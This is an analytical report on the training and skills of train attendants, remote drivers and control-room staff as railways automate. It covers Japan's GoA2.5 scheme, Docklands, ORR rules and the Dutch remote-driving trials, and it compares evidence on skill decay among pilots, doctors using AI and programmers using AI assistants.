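Japan's scheme for GoA2.5 applies the same idea to most of the driver's job. The ministry's panel started with someone without a driver's licence and worked out which tasks they could safely be given. Under its rule, the attendant may do a task only if a human mistake in it cannot lead to a collision and it does not require the kind of judgement a driver is responsible for.

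When a railway sends out an alarm to stop trains near an accident, a driver works out how to brake so as to stop before reaching the obstruction. MLIT's panel considers this task unsuitable for an attendant and wants the equipment to brake automatically. At most, the attendant may press a simple switch on hearing an unmistakable alarm, which the panel regards as passing on a message rather than making a decision.

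The attendant's two main duties are to make an emergency stop if they see danger ahead and to lead passengers off the train. Other duties depend on the equipment. On a line built for GoA3 or GoA4, the doors and the departure can be automatic. On simpler lines, the attendant works the doors, confirms that it is safe to leave and presses a button that makes ATO start the train. The panel doesn't count pressing this button as driving, because the equipment must keep trains apart even if the attendant presses it at the wrong moment.

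Attendants need no licence and do not have to be able to drive, but they normally need the same physical abilities as a driver. For example, they need the same eyesight to see a car on a level crossing and react in time. Railways that want to use conductors who fall short of this standard must first examine the line and the equipment closely.

The attendant has fewer ways of responding to danger than a driver. If someone is standing close to the track, a driver can slow down and watch what happens, but the attendant can only sound the horn or make an emergency stop. The attendant might hesitate because an unnecessary stop delays the train, so the panel asks railways to train attendants to stop without hesitating and wants trials to check that they do. Such a check would be more informative than a written question about when to press the button, which most attendants could presumably answer.

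The panel relies on equipment to limit what the attendant can do. For example, a railway can withhold the key that unlocks the manual controls, or design the train so that nobody can intervene manually during automatic operation. Attendants can have a separate key for automatic operation, without which the train will not start. Except on underground or elevated lines, the train must stop by itself if the attendant is incapacitated. If the emergency stop fails to slow the train, the attendant is expected to apply a backup brake.

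After an emergency stop, the railway can restart the train, send a driver or lead the passengers off, just as it can with a driverless train. At GoA2.5, the attendant enters the restart command on the controller's instruction, and ATO drives on. The controller must first question the attendant or look at video, because restarting a derailed train could make the accident much worse. If part of the system has failed, the railway may be able to move the train slowly using the parts of ATO that still work. An attendant who cannot reach the control room may decide alone on an urgent evacuation, which is perhaps the hardest decision in the job.

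Overruns are a bigger nuisance at GoA2.5 than at GoA2. When a train passes its stopping point, the panel would normally have the equipment reverse it automatically or the railway send a driver. It allows attendants to use a control to reverse the train only where waiting would seriously disrupt a busy line and the railway has found a method that is certain to be safe. A line with stopping accuracy as poor as Metrorail's in 2025 would be a bad candidate for GoA2.5, since attendants would often have to wait for help with a fault that a driver could deal with on the spot.

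The panel's list of training topics follows from these duties. It covers emergency stops, evacuation, the backup brake and vehicle inspection, as well as doors, departure checks and data entry where the attendant does them. Attendants may inspect only what their training has covered. The scheme sets no minimum hours, common examination or renewal interval, and each railway writes its own programme to suit its equipment and the attendant's role. A railway's course may be well designed, but without a public licence there is no common standard for comparing attendants at different companies.

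### JR Kyushu's service

JR Kyushu, the main railway company on the island of Kyushu, began commercial GoA2.5 service on its Kashii Line in March 2024. The line is 25 km long and has 16 stations and 46 level crossings, according to Fukuoka Now's *Automation test at JR Kyushu Kashii Line*. It is much more exposed to cars and pedestrians than the elevated lines used by Japan's earlier driverless trains.

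JR Kyushu wanted to prepare for a shortage of drivers as the population declines, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu launches driverless trains on Kashii Line*. Japanese rules assumed that GoA3 and GoA4 trains would have protection equipment that receives signal information continuously from the track, which would be very expensive to install on rural lines. The Kashii Line therefore uses a cheaper system, in which the train receives signal information only when it passes beacons on the track. The train can miss a signal change that happens while it is between beacons, and the system does not check its speed all the way down to a standstill.

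*Introduction of Automatic Train Operation system in JAPAN* (Hiraguri and Fujita, 2022) describes how engineers filled these gaps with fail-safe ATO equipment that performs some of the safety functions. On European main lines, by contrast, ATO is outside the safety-critical system. On Kashii-type lines, MLIT's panel also has the attendant watch for stop signals and make an emergency stop on seeing one. So the attendant has more to do and needs more training where the railway has spent less on equipment. The panel still requires the equipment to keep trains apart without relying on the attendant.

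Before moving to unlicensed staff, JR Kyushu ran trains automatically with licensed drivers on board from December 2020 until March 2024, after an earlier year of trials, according to JTTRI (2025), a Japanese transport research institute. This gave the company more than three years to find out how often a driver was needed. Ando (2025) recounts in *Analysis of Railway Innovation from the Perspective of Institutional Logic* that the company also promoted changes in regulation.

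JR Kyushu plans to extend the system to parts of the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines by late 2027 for about ¥3 billion, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations*. The system will start between Mojiko and Kokura and between Kokura and Usa, again with drivers on board at first. Elsewhere in Japan, JTTRI reports that Nankai Electric Railway has been running trials towards GoA2.5 on its Wakayamako Line since August 2023, and that Tokyo Metro planned to start trials on the Marunouchi Line in 2025.

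The Kashii Line shows that a railway can run this kind of service with level crossings and unlicensed staff. But the service has run for less than three years on one fairly short line, so it provides much less evidence about rare emergencies, when an attendant's narrower training would matter most.

### GoA3: Docklands attendants who can drive

MLIT's panel expected that railways might later propose letting attendants carry out limited manual operations when something goes wrong, and left open whether those attendants would then need a licence. The Docklands Light Railway already had a similar arrangement in 1991. Its trains normally run without a driver, and an attendant, called a passenger service agent, travels on board to help passengers and check tickets. The trains have no cab, but the attendant can unlock a set of controls at the front.

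RAIB's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010), a report by Britain's rail accident investigators, describes two manual modes. In the first, the attendant drives with full automatic protection, so the train brakes if the attendant goes too fast or tries to leave before the signalling has set a route. The second, emergency shunt mode, is for when the signalling has failed, and it offers only limited protection and restricts the train to 20 km/h, a quarter of the railway's top speed. An attendant may use it only when a controller tells them to.

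The training described in that report covered the emergency shunt procedure and how to check the points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another. Attendants learned to look at the rails themselves and at an indicator beside the track, and to stop if the indicator was dark. The course ended with practical and classroom tests. Attendants also get practice outside emergencies. In *Things you only know if you're a DLR operator* (FitzGerald, 2019), one explains that he and his colleagues drive trains to and from the depot and after breakdowns.

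On 10 March 2009 an attendant with a year's experience was driving in emergency shunt mode after a signalling failure. He had used the mode about once a day on average since his training, so he was in practice. The controller should have locked the points ahead before letting him move, but wrongly assumed that the train's position was already preventing them from moving. The points moved just as the train was starting. The points indicator went dark because its red lamp had failed, and the attendant did not notice this or the position of the rails. The train derailed at about 10 km/h, and none of the 80 passengers was hurt.

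Both men had met the railway's requirements. The attendant had passed his tests, and a week earlier the controller had passed his annual assessment, which included the emergency shunt procedure. RAIB concluded that the controller knew and understood the procedure. He failed to apply it because he had misread the situation, after choosing a simpler screen display that did not show which sections of track were occupied. A test of the procedure would reveal this error only if it also required him to work out where the train was.

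The attendant's training had more obvious weaknesses. The points lay where two tracks joined in his direction of travel, and the course had emphasised this layout much less than points where tracks divide. RAIB found the assessment of driving over points inadequate, and the training material did not fully match the written procedure. The operating company did not formally monitor the quality of its training or audit its trainers. Daily practice could not make up for this, because the points were presumably in the right position on most days, and an attendant could drive over them without looking carefully and never learn that his checks were inadequate.

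Attendants depend on their equipment for simpler duties too. According to RAIB's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station*, a train door closed on a passenger's coat, and the attendant on board did not know because CCTV faults kept him from seeing that door. Even an attendant who was excellent at checking doors could have missed it.

### Keeping the skill or removing the task

These railways follow two strategies. Metrorail keeps someone with full driving skills on board and has to maintain those skills. Japan's GoA2.5 scheme removes driving from the job and qualifies the attendant for the remaining duties. Docklands combines the two, since its attendants learn to drive but rely on automatic protection or a low speed limit to limit the effects of their mistakes.

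Keeping the driving skill makes sense if the automatic equipment will sometimes need a person to take over quickly, or if the railway chooses not to use the equipment in some conditions. People then need to drive manually often enough to stay in practice. On Docklands in 2009, attendants got much of that practice from driving during faults. On the morning of the derailment, a major signalling failure put every train into emergency shunt mode for the first hour of service, and the signalling around the junction then failed eight times in two and a half hours. Better signalling would have made the railway safer but given attendants less practice, so a railway that improves its equipment has to replace the lost practice with scheduled drives or simulator sessions.

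Removing the task demands much more of the equipment, which has to keep trains apart whatever the attendant does, stop safely when it fails, and rarely fail. On that morning in Docklands, a railway with attendants who could not drive would have needed a driver for every running train at once. Passengers would have had to wait, possibly on a viaduct, or walk along the track. Some railways may be able to have staff drive trains remotely instead of sending anyone, but those staff then need to be able to drive.

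One advantage of the Japanese approach is that an attendant who never drives has no driving skill to lose, so the railway can spend its training time on emergency stops and evacuations. It can also test most of the job directly, for example by staging an obstacle to see whether the attendant stops the train. A driver's test leaves much more of the job unchecked. The Japanese approach seems the better choice for a quiet line with reliable equipment and drivers within reach. On a crowded metro with frequent faults, it would probably be worth paying to keep people on board who can drive.

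Neither strategy removes the need for drivers. When a GoA2.5 train can move only under manual control, the person the railway sends needs a driver's full skill, and may have to use it on a line where trains normally drive themselves. JR Kyushu can still draw on people who drive every day on its other lines. As it automates more of those lines, its drivers will have fewer places to practise.

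## What must control-room staff be able to do when there is no crew on board?

At GoA4, no staff are on board to brake for a trespasser, reassure passengers or check a jammed door. The equipment does the routine parts of this work, and control-room staff do most of the rest. They monitor many trains at once, using alarms, data and camera pictures. When a train fails, they must work out why, talk to the passengers, and then restart the train, drive it remotely or send someone to it.

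On a conventional railway, controllers learn much of what they know about a faulty train by asking its driver. Drivers also notice problems nobody asked them to look for, such as rough track or a flooded cutting. A railway without crews has to get this information from sensors and cameras, and its controllers must be able to interpret it.

### What the British regulator asks for

Britain's Office of Rail and Road (ORR) has published principles for unattended passenger trains, *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). The system as a whole must be at least as safe as one with human drivers and controllers. The train must react to many dangers by itself, but people still decide most of what happens next.

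| Event | What the train does | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| The train detects an obstacle on the line | Brakes to a stop | Whether it can continue |
| The doors repeatedly fail to close | Keeps them open and raises an alarm | Whether to reset them |
| A passenger uses the alarm between stations | Alerts the controller and sends camera pictures | Where the train should stop to get help |
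| A passenger opens a door between stations | Makes an emergency stop and alerts the controller | Whether it can restart |
| There is a fire near the line ahead | Stays out of the area | Whether it can pass safely |
| The train finds a safety-critical fault in itself | Reports the fault to the control room | Whether to stop it at once or withdraw it later |

After an obstacle, a door problem or a fire, the person who lets the train move must first record the suspected cause and confirm that it is safe to continue. This is a sensible precaution, because a controller who has seen many false alarms may reset the next one out of habit without looking closely. Someone in a hurry could still write down a plausible cause without checking it, so an assessor should compare some of the records with the camera footage and the train's data.

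Diagnosing a fault remotely is probably the hardest of these duties to test. Suppose a train brakes in a tunnel because it has detected an obstacle, but the camera shows an empty track. The sensor may be dirty, a plastic bag may have blown past, or a person may have stepped out of view. ORR does not let a train continue unattended when there is good reason to suspect that someone is on the track, so the controller must judge how good the reason is. In the Docklands derailment of 2009, the controller knew the procedure but was wrong about the train's situation. A test for GoA4 controllers should therefore give them incomplete information and check whether they look for more before acting.

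Controllers must also keep passengers calm. Passengers must be able to speak to a controller from every carriage, and the train must report a fault in this system as it would any other safety-critical fault. The railway needs an evacuation plan, with timings, that works anywhere on the line and is at least as effective as having staff on board. This is hard to achieve because a controller has only a loudspeaker to persuade 200 people to stay in a dark train. In a survey of 519 Europeans, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, found strong acceptance of GoA2 and GoA3 but significantly less acceptance of GoA4, partly because there would be no staff on the train.

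If the train can't continue by itself, ORR offers three ways to recover it after the passengers have left. Someone can drive it from a console on board, an operator can drive it from the control room, or another train can fetch it. Anyone driving from the console or the control room must have a clear view of the track ahead and keep to a reduced maximum speed.

ORR says repeatedly that the people who make these decisions must be competent and authorised, but it does not prescribe an examination, a minimum amount of training or a renewal interval. As with other safety-critical work in Britain, the employer must decide what competence means and how to test it.

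### A training trial for remote drivers

R2DATO, an EU-funded research project on automated trains, tested a training course for remote drivers in 2025. Drivers from NS, the main Dutch passenger operator, controlled a regional train between Hengelo and Enschede from a desk in Utrecht, about 116 km away. The 8 km route carries other traffic and has a top speed of 125 km/h. The train had no passengers, and a safety driver in the cab could take over at any time.

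Remote driving could serve as a fallback for automatic operation or as a routine way to move trains. The project also ran a train at GoA4 on this route, with remote driving as the fallback, according to Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026). A railway could use remote driving routinely for trips between the station and the yard, which would save staff from travelling to each train. The saving is not guaranteed, because remote driving may itself require additional staff, according to Europe's Rail's *Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026).

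In the course described in *Training guidelines, operational guidelines and instructions, training material* (Braakman, van Schadewijk and Lammers, 2026), trainees received a written briefing two working days in advance. On the day, a trainer gave each of them a 30-minute lesson on the cameras, the controls and what to do if the connection failed. They then drove three runs of about ten minutes each, with less help from the trainer each time.

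All the trainees quickly learned to accelerate and brake. They had more trouble with situational awareness, which means knowing where the train is and what is happening around it. Most found it hard to judge the distance to a buffer or a point on the platform, and to stop in the right place from high speed. They improved when the crew on the train told them where it had actually stopped, but a remote driver at GoA4 would have no crew to tell them.

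*Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) covers 92 runs, about 750 km in all, between June and September 2025. After the training runs, trains stopped an average of 0.3 metres from the marker at the intermediate station. That average counts stops before the marker as positive and stops beyond it as negative, so the errors cancel out, and some trains stopped more than 20 metres away. Several drivers reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, and explained that they could not feel the train's movement as they would in the cab.

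The most serious error came from a driver whom the test leader had just complimented on how quickly he was getting used to the system. The train passed a yellow signal, which was very unusual on that route. He braked slightly, as the protection system required, but later said he had not consciously noticed the signal. He was unsure whether the next signal was yellow or red, decided it was yellow, and told the crew so. It was red, and the safety driver stopped the train in time. The driver said afterwards that the compliment had made him overconfident and that he had been trying to drive more as he normally would. The cameras also made it hard to tell red from yellow.

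The project did not publish the number of trainees, but there were probably ten or more, since each test day had a different remote driver and at most ten runs. Seven drivers answered the questionnaire on motion sickness, and two of them reported various minor symptoms. Braakman and colleagues did not collect exact statistics on the participants, but all were qualified drivers who had worked alone for at least a year, and some had more than 20 years' experience. Some had volunteered, and others came from a department that tests trains and were used to new equipment.

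The trial provides little evidence about emergencies because the researchers left out equipment failures and other abnormal situations. It also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the drivers would have done with a different course. Braakman and colleagues knew from earlier research that remote car drivers found braking especially hard, but did not warn the trainees, to see how they would react. A better course might have prevented some of the difficulty. A better desk might have helped too, since the brake lever on the one used responded more strongly at its lowest setting than the lever in the train.

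Braakman and colleagues concluded that three short runs were not enough. In a Swiss study of remote shunting, one or two training runs of about 30 minutes were enough for most participants, who were experienced train drivers, but shunting is slow and gives drivers more time to correct mistakes. In a study of remotely driven cars in Las Vegas, safety drivers had to intervene much less often as the remote drivers gained their first 400 km of experience, and the improvement then levelled off. The Dutch trainees had driven only about 25 km when their training ended. Cars and trains differ too much for a railway to copy the 400 km figure, but it could look for the same levelling off before letting a remote driver work without a safety driver.

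### When the controllers' system does not fit the automation

Even a well-trained controller can struggle if the control room's software and procedures were designed for trains with drivers. Dressler and colleagues report a Dutch simulation of this problem with 26 participants (thirteen traffic controllers, six network controllers and seven train drivers). Traffic controllers set routes and handle incidents in one area, while network controllers reroute, replan or cancel trains across several areas.

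The simulation covered the busy lines around Schiphol Airport and ran on seven days, with a different team each day. In the morning, each team dealt with a set of delayed trains and then with a larger disruption, in which police held a train at the airport and a set of points failed elsewhere. In the afternoon, they dealt with the same two situations, but with every train running automatically at GoA2. After each session, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale. The table gives the averages.

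| Staff | Delays, without ATO | Delays, with ATO | Disruption, without ATO | Disruption, with ATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The increase was statistically significant for the delays but not for the disruption. Participants' average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale over the day.

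The workload rose because the automation used the timetable differently from the staff. Currently, when a Dutch train is late, a traffic controller changes when the system sets the train's route but leaves the planned times alone. An automatic train drives to the planned times, so someone has to change the plan. The network controllers had to do this with software that did not detect or resolve conflicts between trains. The controllers did not consider this version of the system acceptable for real operations.

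These figures are tentative. The groups were small, some ratings were missing, and technical faults sometimes interrupted the simulation. Only five of the traffic controllers and none of the network controllers knew the area beforehand. The automatic sessions always came second, and participants said knowing the scenarios made these sessions easier, so the study may have underestimated the increase. However, the teams had received only brief training in the new functions, which may have had the opposite effect.

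The simulation also tested GoA2, with a driver on every train. At GoA4, the controllers would have had to deal with the trains' faults and passengers as well. More training would not have removed the extra steps the software required, so a railway should fix a mismatch like this before deciding how many trains one person can supervise. It should also test controllers on the system they will use, because good results on the old one may not carry over.

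### Should the EU regulate remote staff now?

The EU's scheme of a public licence and an employer's certificate covers people who drive trains, and it was designed for drivers in cabs. CER, the operators' association, acknowledges that GoA4 raises the question of what qualifications and training control-room staff need, both those who make operational decisions and those who take over in an emergency. It also accepts that the medical requirements will need review if these staff take on additional tasks. But it wants a "study-first approach", with no new requirements in the directive until there is better evidence.

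The best reason to wait before writing a qualification is that the work is still changing. NS used a copy of the driver's desk, while Naumann's *Human Factors evaluation of a tablet based train remote control* describes field tests in which 23 people drove a real train with a tablet. A qualification written for one of these might suit the other badly. Several of the Dutch trainees' difficulties came from the prototype desk. For example, its button for confirming that the driver was alert caused so many unintended emergency stops that the safety driver took over that task after the first day. If regulators had written a syllabus around that desk, railways might have to train people for years to cope with problems that engineers had since solved.

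The main problem with waiting is that it could last 10 to 15 years, which is how long CER says the Commission wants the revised framework to remain stable. If the revision leaves out remote staff, European railways could be running unattended main-line trains well before the next opportunity to add them. Each company would then set its own standard, and those short of staff would have a reason to set it low. On the Dutch course, for example, a standard based only on how fast people learned the basic controls would have made the training look successful after one morning.

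Some requirements also make sense whatever the equipment. Anyone who can restart an unattended train should have to show that they will first find out why it stopped. Remote drivers should have practised handling a lost connection. During the Dutch trial, a festival with 17,500 visitors near the line overloaded the mobile network and made remote driving impossible. The train was designed to brake automatically after two seconds without a connection, but at GoA4 a controller would then have had to deal with the stationary train.

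Waiting for evidence also works only if someone collects it. In their work on a Swiss remote-driving demonstrator, Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must answer questions about people and organisations while the technology is being developed. The Dutch trial addressed some of these questions but did not test the failures for which a GoA4 railway would most need remote drivers.

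It seems better for the directive to set a few minimum requirements now and for regulators to add more specific rules as railways gain experience. The directive could require employers to test remote staff on the system they will use, including its failures, before they work alone, and again after a major change to that system. It need not fix a number of training hours or prescribe a type of desk. These requirements would cost the companies something, but they would have to train these people anyway.

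### Does a remote supervisor need experience as a driver?

For the Dutch trial, NS treated the desk in Utrecht as a driver's cab, so everyone who used it needed a full driver's qualification and knowledge of the train and the route. This was a reasonable precaution at 125 km/h on a busy line, but it means the trial cannot show whether people without driving experience could have done the job.

It does offer some evidence that knowing the route helps. Trainees who knew the line well could zoom the camera in on the places where they expected a signal or a hazard, while the others drove more cautiously or searched for longer. Drivers also relied more than usual on familiar objects beside the track, perhaps because the cameras made distance and speed harder to judge. But a railway could teach someone a route without first employing them as a driver for several years.

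Driving experience can also cause problems at a remote desk. The trainees were used to judging speed partly by sound and movement, and the desk provided neither. They expected the brake lever to respond as it did in the train. The driver who misread the red signal was returning to his usual style of driving on a stretch where he did not expect to be stopped. Someone who had only driven from a desk would not have these habits, but might have a much weaker sense of how a heavy train behaves on wet rails.

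The skills control-room staff need probably depend on their duties. Someone who drives remotely at normal line speed should be a qualified driver with extra training for the desk, at least until there is good evidence that others can do it safely. Someone who diagnoses faults, speaks to passengers and authorises restarts needs to understand the train, the route and the rules, but may not need to have driven for a living. Experience as a traffic controller could be at least as useful as driving experience for that job. ORR's speed limit for recovering a failed train might also make it possible to train people for that task alone.

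A railway could settle much of this by giving drivers, traffic controllers and conductors the same course on the same desk, then comparing how they handle a lost connection, an unexplained stop and a misleading alarm.

A railway could also divide the work, with a few qualified remote drivers supporting a larger number of controllers. If the remote drivers handled routine trips to and from the yard, they would get more regular practice than breakdowns alone would provide.

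## How fast do unused skills fade, and what practice preserves them?

A driver who takes over only when automatic equipment fails may go months without braking a train by hand. How much that driver forgets depends on the kind of skill. Physical control, such as braking smoothly to a mark on the platform, seems to last much longer than procedural knowledge or diagnostic judgement. Procedural knowledge means remembering the steps of a task and their order, such as how to isolate a faulty door. Diagnostic judgement means working out what has gone wrong, such as why a train will not draw power. A driver may need all three skills in one takeover.

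### Studies of skill decay

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues published the best-known review of skill decay. They pooled 178 results from studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice, with a combined sample of 8,719. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports their figures and repeats part of their analysis. On average, performance fell by 0.95 standard deviations, which would take the median trainee down to about the 17th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

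The average fall in skill was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.27 after more than a year. The fall was smaller at one to three months than in the first week probably because the studies at each interval tested different tasks. Several studies had people memorise nonsense syllables, which Tatel suspects are easier to forget than real work. Only three of the 178 results came from intervals of more than a year, so the review is a weak guide to skill loss over a three-year certificate.

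Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but included only skills with a physical component. Accuracy fell by just 0.13 standard deviations within a week and by 2.51 beyond a year, although the second figure comes from seven results.

Tatel then added newer studies, many of them from medicine, to reach 1,352 results from 457 sources. Accuracy declined by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by about 0.06. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of this work, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The difference between the two monthly rates is not statistically significant. But if accuracy does decline faster, someone returning to a task may work at nearly their old pace while making more mistakes,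 and an assessor who judges by fluency could miss the problem.

These averages cover very different tasks. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% of the variation between speed results. Accuracy also faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. A railway that based its retraining interval directly on the average could therefore be badly wrong.

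Tatel's analysis also leaves out purely mental work, such as diagnosing a fault from a screen. Arthur and colleagues had found that people lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more decay on more mentally demanding tasks. It also found more decay on tasks with a fixed series of steps and a definite end, such as a start-up checklist, than on continuous tasks such as steering.

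### Airline pilots

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer measured physical and mental skills separately. They trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

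Airline pilots who supervise an autopilot, by contrast, are still in the cockpit. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports simulator tests of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to practise, but only two also did this with the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

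The pilots' manual flying was a little rusty. On arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 8% of occasions with the autopilot and on 15% when flying entirely by hand, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size.

Navigation was much worse. Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how to work the older equipment, but they had trouble following the chart and deciding what came next. Seven misjudged where a pilot who cannot land must abandon the approach, each by at least two nautical miles. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

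Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults, then introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but fewer investigated it. When the altimeter was faulty, 11 of the 16 pilots checked another instrument, and 12 drifted off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off four or more times.

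Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does and lose them by leaving it to run. This is plausible, but less able pilots may simply daydream more. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so the study cannot show how well they would have navigated ten years earlier. It does show that 623 hours a year in the cockpit did not keep them proficient at a task the computer normally did for them.

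### Train drivers

The *Route Knowledge Study* (2006), from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, analysed incidents in which drivers' knowledge of the line played a part. The most common contributing factor was that the driver had not looked in the right place, for the right information, at the right time. The study linked this to three causes. Some drivers had never met the situation, such as unusual weather. Others had met it too long ago, for example on a diversionary route they rarely drove. And some expected a signal to clear because it usually did. Practice on the route helps with the first two causes but may make the third worse.

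Manual driving skill on an automated line is like knowledge of a diversionary route, in that drivers need it only when something has gone wrong. But the driver and the roster clerk both know when the driver has not been on a route for two years, whereas a driver at GoA2 travels the line every day and may not notice that they could no longer say where to start braking.

CER accepts that drivers may lose skills they no longer use daily under GoA2 and GoA3, but gives no measurements. It suggests that companies may need more simulator training and would let each one decide how much. But it sees no reason for automation to change how often employers examine drivers, and its proposals would make skill loss harder to detect. Its checks on route and vehicle knowledge would apply only after a long absence, so if a shift spent supervising ATO counts as driving, a GoA2 driver would never trigger them.

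Washington's Metrorail could have measured how much skill operators lose under ATO, because ATO returned to the Red Line about six months before it returned to the Blue, Orange and Silver lines. Giving operators from both groups of lines the same simulator test at the start and end of that period would have allowed a comparison of six months of mostly automatic running with six months of manual driving, provided that operators had stayed on their own lines. Any railway that introduces ATO one line at a time could still do this. The test should include faults as well as braking, since the pilots' results suggest that a driver could stop accurately at every platform and still be unable to work out why the train will not move.

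### Doctors working with AI

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres performed worse without AI after the centres introduced a system that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 procedures. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

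Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the season, a longer trend or differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against blaming AI alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

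The doctors had also never stopped doing colonoscopies. They are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like, but they may have become less thorough in searching for one. The study's conclusion, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, refers to a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". If they did become less thorough, the remedy might be to change how they use the system rather than to retrain them to recognise adenomas.

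A Norwegian trial found no such fall (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, this group's final rate was about the same as its first, so they had neither learned much from using the AI nor lost skill.

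However, the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the six experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of them got worse and three got better. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and they were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

The two studies also measured unaided work at different times, Budzyń and colleagues while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues after the AI had gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors work alone again. That would be more reassuring for hospitals than for supervisors of automated systems, who normally have to take over while still used to working with the automation. The Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues is closer to that situation.

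In a third study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection rates without it did not decline. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which makes the effect of the AI hard to isolate.

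### Skills that people never acquire

People who have worked with automation from the start may never have learned the skills that an experienced doctor or driver could lose. Bainbridge raised this concern about process plants in 1983, and it now also applies to programmers who learn their trade with AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading its code and finding errors.

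The AI group scored lower by 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15% of the maximum (the paper gives 17%). The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest in finding errors, the skill a supervisor of a coding agent most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because its members ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The AI group was not significantly faster overall, although four people in the other group ran out of time on the second task.

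How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
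| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Participants were also told to finish as fast as they could and were tested straight away. The experiment lasted about an hour, so we can't tell from it what they would have learned over months in a job. Still, even good programmers had to learn the new library. More than half of the participants had coded for at least seven years, and the AI users scored lower at every level of experience.

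Larger studies of working programmers are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study associates with AI was linked to slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for major competitions. The study's explanation is that competitions that ban AI select people who used it to practise better and exclude those who let it do the practice for them. The data are observational, but they support testing future supervisors without AI, since two people who produce the same work with it may have very different skills.

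Such a test needs a proctor. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings.

Employers may not notice missing skills for some time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data companies collect on AI use show how well people apply skills they already have, but reveal much less about whether newcomers are developing them. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. But a company's output could rise for several years while experienced employees caught the agents' mistakes, and the company might discover the gap only when those employees retired.

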